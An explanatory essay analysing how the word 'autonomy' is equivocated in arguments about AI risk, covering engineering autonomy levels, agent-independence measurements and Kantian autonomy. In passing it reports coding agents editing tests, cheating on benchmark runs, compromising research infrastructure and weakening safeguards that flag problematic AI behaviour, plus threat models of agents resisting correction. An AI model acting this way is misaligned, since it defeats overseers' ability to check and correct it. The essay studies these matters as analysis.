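# Equivocation on "autonomy" in arguments for and against AI risk

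## Two arguments about AI that turn on the word "autonomy"

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for self and law. The Greeks used it to describe cities that made their own laws rather than taking them from a foreign power. Immanuel Kant applied the word to people in the eighteenth century, and biologists and engineers each adopted it for their own purposes in the twentieth. People now speak of autonomous regions, patients, cells and cars. The word is also common in public arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), both among those who fear that AI could bring catastrophe on humanity and among those who think the fear is absurd.

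Three senses of "autonomy" matter for that argument. In engineering, a system is autonomous when it carries out a task without human direction at each step. Kantian autonomy is the capacity of a rational will to give itself the law it acts on, and its opposite, heteronomy, is subjection to a law or purpose that comes from outside. In biology, a system is autonomous when its own processes produce and maintain it as distinct from its surroundings, as a living cell does when it builds and repairs its own membrane.

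The philosopher Gransche writes in *Normgiving Technology?* that the engineer's sense of "autonomy" and the human one are "word-same but content-different", a mere equivocation. He does not ask engineers to give up the word, since anyone who cited Kant to correct them could be corrected in turn by citing its earlier use for Greek cities. The problem arises when a premise is true of machines in one sense and the conclusion drawn from it needs another. Popular arguments about AI make this mistake in both directions. Some people infer from a machine's ability to work independently that it has a will that chooses its own ends, and conclude that AI will rebel. Others observe that machines have no such will, and conclude that there is nothing to fear.

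### How an equivocation fails

An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses, so that it seems valid when it is not. A short guide for students, Texas State University's *Equivocation*, has an example that runs roughly like this:

1. Noisy children are a headache.
2. Aspirin gets rid of a headache.
3. So aspirin gets rid of noisy children.

Both premises are easy to accept, but "headache" means a nuisance in the first and a pain in the second. If it means a pain in both, the first premise is false, since children are not a pain in the head. If it means a nuisance in both, the second is false, since aspirin does not clear traffic jams. If each premise keeps the sense that makes it true, the premises are about different things and the conclusion does not follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* summarises the logician Maurice Finocchiaro's general account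 of this problem, in which one sense of the word makes the inference valid but the premises false, while the other makes the premises true but the inference invalid. Showing that each premise is true in some sense therefore does not defend the argument.

Most equivocations are harder to spot than the one about aspirin. Stoneham (2003), in *On Equivocation*, discusses an argument that people cannot be equal because individuals differ, and so socialism, which presupposes equality, is mistaken. "Equality" might mean sameness of outcome or equal treatment, and the two are close enough that nobody can tell from the words alone whether the arguer equivocates. One has to ask for her reasons. Stoneham concludes that equivocation is a fault in a person's reasons and not in the logic. Whichever single sense we give the word, the equivocator lacks grounds for at least one premise.

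Someone accused of equivocating can therefore reply fairly by choosing one sense and defending every premise in that sense. Even if the argument does equivocate, its conclusion may still be true, and someone else may have a good argument for it.

### Agents and their goals

Like "autonomy", the word "agent" has a thin technical meaning and a richer everyday one. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that an agent, in AI research, is a program, computer or robot that can execute the commands of programmers, users or other programs. Specialists in AI risk usually require somewhat more. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as the ability to act autonomously, make and carry out plans, use tools and pursue goals, and adopts a division of it into four dimensions: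 autonomy, efficacy, complexity of goals, and generality. A chess program has great efficacy but almost no generality, while an AI coding agent, which may work on a piece of software for hours or days with nobody watching each step, has a good deal of both.

Philosophers of mind and action tend to set an even higher bar for agency. They tie it to self-government, as *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) points out, so they would not count many of the systems that engineers call autonomous as agents. Everyone would call a conscientious adult an agent, but people disagree about whether a coding agent is one. In a technical paper, the word "agent" does not necessarily imply a mind.

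"Goal" is also ambiguous. In ordinary speech, to have a goal is to want something. In the functional sense, a goal is an outcome that a system's choices reliably steer towards, whether or not it feels or cares about anything. The evidence for such a goal is that the system adjusts when something blocks its way. If an opponent closes off one line of attack, a chess program finds another and still reaches checkmate. A bacterium swimming towards sugar turns to follow it when the sugar moves. A thermostat is the simplest case, since it adjusts one thing to hold one temperature, but it too runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window.

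The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders make a related argument. In reply to the complaint that artificial agents have no goals, they count goal-oriented behaviour as having goals. Gransche objects that a system can orient itself to goals that other people gave it, which is heteronomy. He is right that steering towards an outcome does not amount to self-government, but this does not undermine the functional sense of "autonomy", which does not imply self-government.

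A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because that helps with something else. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent may first free some disk space, install a missing library and look for a password. These are instrumental goals, and the agent would drop any of them if it found a shorter route. A final goal need not be one the agent chose, and it need not be noble or even sensible.

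Theorists often represent final goals as a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. An agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to weighs each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*), and an ideally rational agent takes the action with the largest sum. Suppose the coding agent can patch a fault quickly, with a 60 per cent chance of a working program, or rewrite the whole module, with a 90 per cent chance. A working program has a utility of 10, or 8 if it is delayed by a rewrite, and a broken one has a utility of 0. The patch then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the rewrite 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the agent rewrites the module.

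In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The numbers describe a pattern of choice, not an amount of pleasure, and the function need not appear anywhere in the machine's code.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks real systems fit the picture badly. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rejects the assumption that AI models pursue one coherent, narrow goal. He says they pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from.

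### Writing a program and training a model

That remark about learning from human writing refers to how developers now make AI systems, which differs from what most people picture when they hear "program". The programmer of a traditional chess program writes its rules by hand, such as counting a rook as five pawns, looking a set number of moves ahead, and preferring the line with the best score. If the program plays badly, somebody can in principle find the rule responsible and change it.

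Developers of a modern model also write code, but that code sets up a network with a vast number of adjustable values and a procedure for adjusting them. The procedure runs the network on an example, scores the output, and shifts the values slightly to make better-scoring outputs more likely, then repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model first learns to predict text, and further training then favours answers and actions that receive a high reward from people or automatic checks. The model's behaviour results from these adjustments, so nobody wrote it down beforehand, and people can't simply read it from the finished network. Amodei compares the process to growing something rather than building it.

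In *Autonomy*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook on the ethics of AI, Wheeler retells an old, possibly untrue story about a system meant to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. Most of the enemy tanks in its training pictures were under cloudy skies and most of the friendly ones were under clear skies, so the system learned to recognise the weather. This would have happened even if every training label were correct.

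When something similar happens to a system that pursues goals, specialists call it goal misgeneralisation. The model learns a goal that produces good results in training but diverges from the intended one elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues use "reward hacking" for a different failure, in which the system exploits a badly specified reward. For example, if developers reward a coding agent for passing tests that it can edit, it may learn to edit them. In either case, the goal the developers intended, the reward they used in training, and the goal the finished system pursues can all differ.

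### The two arguments

The rebellion argument, with the sense of the key word marked wherever it occurs, goes as follows:

1. AI systems are autonomous (they have operational independence).
2. Whatever is autonomous (has Kantian autonomy) sets its own goals.
3. So AI systems will set their own goals.
4. So AI systems will turn on us.

The word changes meaning between line 1 and line 2. People believe the first premise because they have seen cars drive themselves and software agents work through the night. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) observes that such systems take their goals and rules from outside and then pursue the task flexibly. People believe the second premise because of what they know about autonomous people, where the word has Kant's sense or a looser one in which a person chooses her ends as well as her principles. *Constitutive Components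 for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws this distinction between "weak autonomy", which is independence in choosing the means to goals that somebody else supplies, and "strong autonomy", which includes the ability to define one's own goals and values. The step from line 3 to line 4, from independent goals to hostile ones, would need its own support even if nobody had equivocated.

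The obedience argument runs the other way:

1. AI systems are not autonomous (they lack Kantian autonomy): they have no will of their own and do what people programmed them to do.
2. Whatever is not autonomous (lacks operational independence) does only what people direct it to do.
3. So AI systems do only what people direct them to do.
4. So AI systems cannot endanger us.

Here too the meaning of "autonomous" shifts between the first two lines of the argument, and the shift is harder to catch because speakers usually leave the second line unstated. The meaning of "programmed" shifts as well. People wrote and ran the training code, but the conclusion requires the stronger claim that they specified the resulting behaviour. In a common variant, the speaker says that a machine is not alive and therefore wants nothing, which puts biological autonomy into the first premise and leaves the rest unchanged.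 Amodei describes and rejects a version of the obedience argument: nobody worries that a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, will go rogue and murder people, because such impulses have nowhere to come from, so there is no reason to worry about AI.

Wheeler openly states the intuition behind both arguments, that the threat of a hostile superintelligence arises only when a machine is a fully autonomous agent. He avoids equivocation by distinguishing full autonomy from the milder kind found in self-driving cars and weapons, where people hand over control of some activity, and he suggests that the milder kind is arguably the more pressing concern. Taken strictly, "only when" supports the comforting argument but not the alarming one, because it implies that a machine without full autonomy poses no threat of that sort but leaves open whether a fully autonomous machine would be hostile.

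### The argument that specialists give

Uuk and colleagues survey several versions of the argument for catastrophic AI risk, by Leonard Dung, Joseph Carlsmith, Richard Ngo and others. The versions share the same core. Companies are building AI agents that are increasingly good at planning and acting across many kinds of task. Nobody yet has a reliable way to train such agents to have the goals their developers intend. Resources, continued operation and freedom from interference will usually help an agent reach its goal, whatever that goal is, a claim known as instrumental convergence. A sufficiently capable agent with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction and gather power, and people could permanently lose control of it. Researchers who take this risk seriously mostly do not argue that machines will become conscious and decide to rebel.

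People who accept the outline of this case disagree about how strong it is. Amodei considers the danger real, but he thinks defenders who call disaster inevitable mistake a loose argument about incentives for a proof. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They were rating the quality of the evidence, not estimating the odds, and their main complaint was that the experiments took place in artificial settings.

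The specialists' own vocabulary still encourages the confusion. Uuk and colleagues say that loss of control requires autonomy, by which they mean the ability to operate without a human at each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its loss-of-control scenarios AI systems that undermine control measures "in pursuit of their own goals". A reader with Kant in mind will take this to mean a machine that has given itself its own laws. On the functional reading, a system's own goals are the ones its choices steer towards, wherever they came from. In the specialists' argument, they come from training that went wrong.

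## Autonomy in engineering: working without human direction

Engineers needed a word for machines that keep working while nobody steers them, and undersea vehicles were an early case. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who described ten ways for a person and a computer to share control of such a vehicle. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Halfway up, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person agrees. One level higher, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time. At the top, the computer acts without consulting anyone, but someone else has still decided what the vehicle is there to do.

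A system can have a lot of operational independence (freedom from step-by-step human direction) in one respect and little in another. A Mars rover picks its own path between rocks, but people on Earth choose which rock it should visit. A lift runs unattended for months, but in a shaft where very little changes. Describing a system's independence properly requires saying who sets its task, who chooses the means, who approves its actions, how long it runs unattended and how varied its surroundings are.

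Even within engineering, "autonomy" has more than one meaning. The 2023 HIIG essay *The age of machine autonomy?* borrows a distinction from Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues between self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock to recharge is fairly self-sufficient, but its owner still chooses which rooms it cleans. Bradshaw's group considers "autonomous system" a misnomer, strictly speaking, because nothing is wholly self-sufficient or wholly self-directed.

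### Definitions for robots, cars and software

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives. An autonomous agent makes up for incomplete or wrong prior knowledge by learning. A vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt usually collects is more autonomous in this sense than one that follows a fixed route. Margaret Boden, whose account Wheeler discusses, likewise counts a machine as more autonomous if its own past has shaped its behaviour, so that two machines that start out identical can come to respond differently. Autonomy in this sense has little to do with supervision, since a vacuum cleaner can learn while its owner watches. It also doesn't involve a change of purpose, since the machine learns where to clean without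 reconsidering whether to clean.

Robotics engineers often judge a machine's autonomy by how much supervision it needs and in what circumstances. The US standards agency NIST, in its framework of autonomy levels for unmanned systems, defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve the goals its operators assign to it. The framework grades a vehicle by the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from a human operator. The car industry's main standards body, SAE International, has six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a person could). It advises against calling any of them autonomous, because the word suggests self-government and even the most advanced driving system obeys its user's commands.

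Wheeler's milder sense of autonomy, in which people cede control to a machine within some domain, fits these cases well. It describes an arrangement between people and a machine, so we can infer little from it about how clever the machine is. A hospital could cede control of a drug pump to a very simple rule, and its patients would depend on that rule as much as on a sophisticated one.

### One AI agent at five levels

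Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. In their running example, the model, the tools, the computer and the request all stay the same. A user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only her own role changes:

1. As an operator, she plans and does the research herself. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports when she clicks a button and completes lines of code.
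2. As a collaborator, she edits a plan that the agent drafts, and they divide the work. She can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. As a consultant, she gives feedback while the agent plans and does the work. She can pause it and request changes, but she can't take over.
4. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something that requires her consent.
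5. As an observer, she receives a finished report. The agent finds its own way round obstacles, and she can read its activity log but can't redirect it. Her only control is an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, and that autonomy does not automatically increase with capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator but does sums in the background all day has little agency but a great deal of autonomy.

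Feng and colleagues' levels measure an agent's independence from its user, which may be another AI agent. An agent could therefore be at level 1, taking direction at every turn, with no human involved. Assessing human oversight requires tracing the chain of requests back to a person.

### Comparing a thermostat with a coding agent

Applied to some very different systems, the questions about tasks, means, approval, time and surroundings give answers that don't line up.

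| | Who sets the task | Who chooses the means | Who approves actions | Time unattended | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The householder | Its designer | Nobody | Months or years | One temperature |
| Bacterium | Nobody | Its own chemistry | Nobody | Its whole life | A changing mix of chemicals |
| Chess program | The user | The program, by rules its programmer wrote | Nobody | A game | A board with fixed rules |
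| AI coding agent | The user | Mostly the agent | The user, for some actions or none | Seconds to days | Files, programs and often the internet |
| Conscientious adult | Herself or an employer | Mostly herself | Usually nobody | Most of her life | Almost anything |

The thermostat ranks above the coding agent if autonomy is measured by time unattended, but last if it is measured by the variety of its surroundings. It has no autonomy by Russell and Norvig's test, because it doesn't learn. The bacterium trivially meets the definition of operational independence, because no human directs it. The conscientious adult may have little operational independence. For example, a clerk who needs her manager's signature on every letter has less than the thermostat, though nobody would conclude that the thermostat is better at judging how to live.

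### Measuring independence

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and ran AI agents on the same ones. For each agent they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to *t*, the time a task takes a person:

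P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so the agent has an even chance of completing a task of length *h*. METR calls *h* the 50 per cent time horizon. In the 2025 paper it was about 110 minutes for the leading models.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published METR's newest measurements of the length of task AI agents can complete, using an enlarged set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The agents did much worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found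 none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

The trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the analysis in several ways and changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent each time, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

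A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explicitly rejects reading a week-long horizon as a week of unsupervised work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked in real use before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that people were learning to trust the agent with more. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the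 agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that by October agents were completing 35 per cent of tasks of that length without human help, up from 13 per cent in March, and 46 per cent of two- to four-hour tasks, up from 23 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not account for all of the increase. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

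These workplace figures are far below what the benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. He takes this to refute the charts, but the gap may instead reflect the different kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while office work depends on earlier conversations and unstated preferences. METR warns that agents do worse on messy tasks. The workplace figures seem the better guide to how much anyone can safely leave to an agent.

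### Independence in a task and authority over decisions

None of these measurements shows who is in charge. In November 2026, Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reported that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he favours surrendering human free will to machines. He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, from an AI that governs society.

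A self-driving car may complete a whole journey without human direction, but its passenger still chooses the destination, legislators set the speed limit, and a regulator can order it off the road. An AI that governed would make such decisions for other people, and might decide who could overrule it. The AI agents in OpenAI's research division currently have a great deal of autonomy in carrying out tasks but little power to govern. They write code and monitor experiments for hours, while people set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or release a model.

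A system can also have authority with hardly any independence. Suppose a parole board has to approve each of a program's recommendations, and always does. The program is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale because a human approves its decisions, but it effectively decides who goes free. Feng and colleagues also worry about this kind of rubber-stamping. It can also be unclear whether agents that work independently have authority. If a city left each bus route, benefit claim and building inspection to a separate agent, each agent would be completing a task, but together they would be doing much of the governing.

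### More actions between checks

Independence adds to risk by giving errors more time to spread before anyone checks the work. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a harmful mistake at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one mistake in *n* steps is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 10 per cent for 10 steps and 63 per cent for 100. If a person reviews the work every ten steps, a mistake can spoil at most nine more steps before the reviewer can catch it. If the reviews come every hundred steps, it can spoil up to 99. Real mistakes aren't independent. An agent may repair a fault after a test fails, or it may misread the request at the start and build a day's work on the misreading.

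The volume of work makes checking even harder. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research division was getting 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour, so its staff couldn't have followed it all as it happened even if they had done nothing else. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had worried about this kind of human slowness in 1960. Some actions also can't be undone. Anthropic classified only 0.8 per cent of its agents' actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that was about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million.

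Unattended agents also tend to have wider access. If nobody will be there to enter a password, someone has to give it to the agent beforehand, and the agent's mistakes can then affect anything it has access to. Two incidents at OpenAI involved this kind of harm, and neither required an agent with authority over anyone. In July 2026 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. In October, according to EconoTimes, it reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

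Several researchers conclude that fully autonomous AI should not be built. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that the risks to people rise as they give up more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed some 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), by Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, adds that models have already practised deception and bypassed human control, and calls for permanent "responsible human oversight".

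Mitchell and colleagues and Adewumi and colleagues may not oppose the same thing. For Mitchell and colleagues, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance, which is close to what a coding agent does on a permissive setting. Adewumi and colleagues mean a system that has no responsible oversight and also develops its own objectives. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but one of the scales it compares limits the top level to systems that can do all tasks without oversight. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, would place an agent that writes a single report at the top level of their scale.

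One argument for delegation is that constant supervision doesn't work very well. Someone who must approve every action soon stops reading them. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic therefore opposes rules that would make people approve every action, and wants regulators to ask whether someone is in a position to intervene. Feng and colleagues add that a person who doesn't understand complex material can introduce errors the agent would have avoided, and that even level 5 may be justifiable in a sealed environment where mistakes can't affect anything outside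 it.

Anthropic sells the agent in question, and its evidence comes mostly from programming, where people can test the output before they use it. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Still, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The officers in 1980 had other sources of information, enough time to consult them, and the power to stop what came next, but they didn't approve each calculation the warning system made. The argument against full autonomy is a strong case for keeping those safeguards and a much weaker one for requiring human approval at every step.

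None of this shows where an agent's goals come from. Feng and colleagues' user makes the same request at all five levels, so an agent's independence can go from almost none to almost total while its assigned goal stays the same. Two agents can also be equally independent but pursue different goals. One coding agent may work through the night to fix a program, while another works just as long, with equally little help, editing the tests instead. METR's measurements have this problem, and its staff have to review suspicious runs to find the ones in which an agent cheated.

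Some definitions of autonomy do include setting one's own goals. On the three-level scale that Adewumi and colleagues take from Bernard Zeigler, for example, a system at the highest level develops its own objectives. But Adewumi and colleagues already consider autonomous weapons at the middle level an existential threat if nobody responsible is overseeing them. Weapons at that level adapt to their surroundings but pursue objectives somebody else set.

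## Autonomy in Kant: a will that gives itself its own law

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant defines autonomy as "the property of the will through which it is a law to itself". He uses the word for the principle on which a will acts, however closely anyone supervises it. An engineer can therefore call a machine autonomous even though somebody else chose its goal, but Kant could not have done so.

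People act on general policies, which Kant calls maxims, such as "Whenever a shop gives me too much change, I keep it." A will is a law to itself when it acts only on maxims that it could will as laws for everyone. The requirement to act only on such maxims is the categorical imperative, the basic principle of Kant's ethics. It is categorical because it applies to a person whatever she wants.

A heteronomous will takes its law from something it wants. Its principles are what Kant calls hypothetical imperatives, which have the form "I ought to do this because I want that". Someone who avoids lying in order to keep her good name follows a hypothetical imperative, and she no longer has any reason to be honest if a lie would not damage her good name. Even her own desires count as an outside source of law. Kant calls the wish to be happy an "alien impulse", since it comes from human nature and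 then determines what she does. He also counts any morality founded on the will of God as heteronomous.

### Why a free will is a will under moral laws

Many people think of a free will as one that no law binds. Kant argues for nearly the opposite:

1. A will is a kind of cause, and a free will is one that can act without outside causes determining it.
2. Every cause operates according to some law, so a will that followed no law at all would be impossible.
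3. The law of a free will can't come from outside, or the will would not be free.
4. So a free will is a law to itself, which means that its principle is to act on maxims that could be laws for everyone.
5. That principle is the categorical imperative. So "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same".

The fourth step is the hardest to accept, because it isn't obvious why a will couldn't give itself a private law that suits nobody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) summarises Kant's answer that a law that may not depend on anyone's desires or circumstances can't apply to one person and not another, so it must be universal.

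Kant argues that a person deciding what to do has to regard herself as free, because she can't treat her own judgment as steered by an outside force. He doesn't claim to have proved that anyone is free. Seen from outside, as an event in nature, her decision has causes like any other. Kant thinks she can and must take both standpoints.

A free will is "under moral laws" in the sense that the laws bind it, even if it doesn't always obey them. Kant's example is a scoundrel who admires honesty and kindness and wishes he had them, but gives in to his inclinations. The law he breaks is still his own, and he recognizes its authority while breaking it. Only a purely rational being, without inclinations, would always do what the law requires.

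### Personal autonomy

People who praise someone's autonomy today usually mean something less demanding than Kant did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this personal autonomy, which a person can show in any part of her life, and distinguishes it from Kant's moral autonomy. Theories of personal autonomy typically require competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, meaning that the desires a person acts on are in some sense her own.

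The best-known account of authenticity comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants to be free of that craving. If she smokes, she does what she feels like doing, but she acts on a desire she would rather not have. For Frankfurt, she acts freely only when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. Critics reply that her wish to be free of the craving may be no more her own than the craving is. Someone who grew up under oppression may sincerely endorse the desires her oppressors taught her. If she has to confirm that endorsement by reflecting further, she has to confirm the further reflection too, and so on without end.

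Frankfurt's test places no limit on what a person may desire. An art forger who reflects for years on her trade and wholeheartedly endorses it can pass, but Kant would call her heteronomous. If everyone forged paintings whenever it paid, the forgeries would fool nobody, so she couldn't will that everyone do it.

### Applying Kant's test to machines

A thermostat has no will, so strictly speaking it is neither autonomous nor heteronomous. But Kant also uses "heteronomy" more widely, for anything in nature that something else causes to act, and a thermostat is heteronomous in that sense. So is a bacterium, although nobody assigned it a goal. Its chemistry makes it swim towards sugar, and it can't consider whether it ought to.

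A chess program is closer to a heteronomous will, since it selects moves for the sake of an end. Its principle has the form of a hypothetical imperative, such as "to get checkmate, sacrifice the queen." It can compare millions of moves, but it never examines whether to pursue checkmate. An AI coding agent told to make a program pass its tests has far more ways to proceed, and it may reject some because its training discouraged them. But as long as it takes the objective as given and looks only for ways to achieve it, the objective is a law from outside.

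The conscientious adult is heteronomous if she returns extra change because she is afraid the shopkeeper will notice, but autonomous if she returns it because she couldn't will that everyone keep such money. The shopkeeper sees the same thing in both cases, so nobody can establish Kantian autonomy just by watching what someone does. Close supervision doesn't remove this autonomy, because a clerk whose manager signs every letter can still refuse, on principle, to write a false one.

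The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) uses Kant's definition to argue that robots are independent but not autonomous. A care robot can remind a patient to take her medicine, but it can't consider whether it should. That seems correct for such a robot. The essay also gives a weaker reason, that robots lack autonomy because programming and outside inputs determine their actions. Kant thought that natural causes determine every human action too, when we view it as an event, and a person's upbringing shapes her principles much as training shapes a model. For Kant, her autonomy depends on whether she adopts a principle because it could be a law for everyone. A machine that simply accepts its objective fails that test. Kant's definition leaves open whether some future machine could pass it, since he wrote about rational beings in general, not only humans.

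### Intelligence without autonomy

In an essay for Aeon, the philosopher Peter Wolfendale argues that autonomy doesn't come with intelligence, so making machines cleverer wouldn't be enough to make them autonomous. He distinguishes intelligence, consciousness and personhood, which people conflate when they ask whether a machine could be like us. AI researchers now usually define intelligence as the capacity to solve problems. Personhood requires more, because a person reasons about which goals to pursue as well as how to achieve them. Wolfendale defines autonomy as the capacity to question our own motivations.

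Wolfendale thinks that saying a thermostat decides or a bacterium chooses is only a convenient analogy. A chess program that gives up its queen to set a trap comes closer to actual reasoning, but only about means. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero can beat any human at chess, but it would never try flipping the board or bribing a judge. Wolfendale expects machines to become inventive and even to acquire a kind of wisdom, by which he means skill in choosing how to approach a problem and reframing it when they get stuck. He says neither ability would make them autonomous.

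Wolfendale's concept of autonomy differs slightly from Kant's and also draws on Hegel. He describes a person as someone with many projects and principles who revises them when they conflict. If one fixed priority determined everything she did, she would not be choosing for herself, because the priority would have come from nature or upbringing. On this account, an agent that maximises a single utility function lacks autonomy, however intelligent it is. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, by contrast, argues that a sufficiently capable AI could change its final goal.

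Wolfendale uses his account to criticise Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the most influential writers on AI risk, for assuming that all agents maximise utility. He says that people's preferences are incomplete and changeable, and that most of what they do doesn't maximise anything. This is a good objection to a theory of persons, but it is less reassuring about machines, because Wolfendale allows that a machine could be highly intelligent without being a person. Such a machine would be unable to question a bad goal, and its intelligence would make it better at achieving that goal.

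### Hooker and Kim's argument that autonomous machines are ethical

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) propose to make machines safe by giving them something close to Kantian autonomy. They think people fear autonomous machines because AI researchers define autonomy as independence from human control, which makes ethics look like another outside constraint that a machine might reject. They compare this mistake to that of a pupil who defends the answer 2 + 2 = 5 as his autonomous choice. They also quote the Kantian philosopher Alan Donagan, who called it "a vulgarity" to think that autonomy is the power to do as one likes.

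Their argument has three premises:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. So autonomous actions cannot be unethical.

The first premise rests on a distinction between actions and mere behaviour. When a mosquito bites someone, chemistry and biology explain the bite, and it would be a mistake to add that the mosquito weighed its options. A hiccup also has causes but no reasons. If the person with hiccups holds her breath because she has heard that this helps, both the causes in her brain and her reasons explain her behaviour. Her reasons needn't be good, only coherent enough for us to see why she did it.

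Hooker and Kim support the third premise by appealing to the universality of reason. If certain reasons justify an action for me, they must justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. From this they derive a generalization principle, which requires my reasons for an action to be consistent with the assumption that everyone who has those reasons acts the same way.

Suppose I lie to someone simply because deceiving her is convenient. My reason applies to everyone who would find it convenient to deceive, so in choosing to lie I endorse lying as a policy for all of them. But if they all lied, nobody would believe them. My reason for lying depends on the lie being believed, so it is inconsistent with the policy I have endorsed. Hooker and Kim's point is that my reasons are incoherent because I am both adopting a policy and rejecting it. They don't predict that other people will start lying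 because I do.

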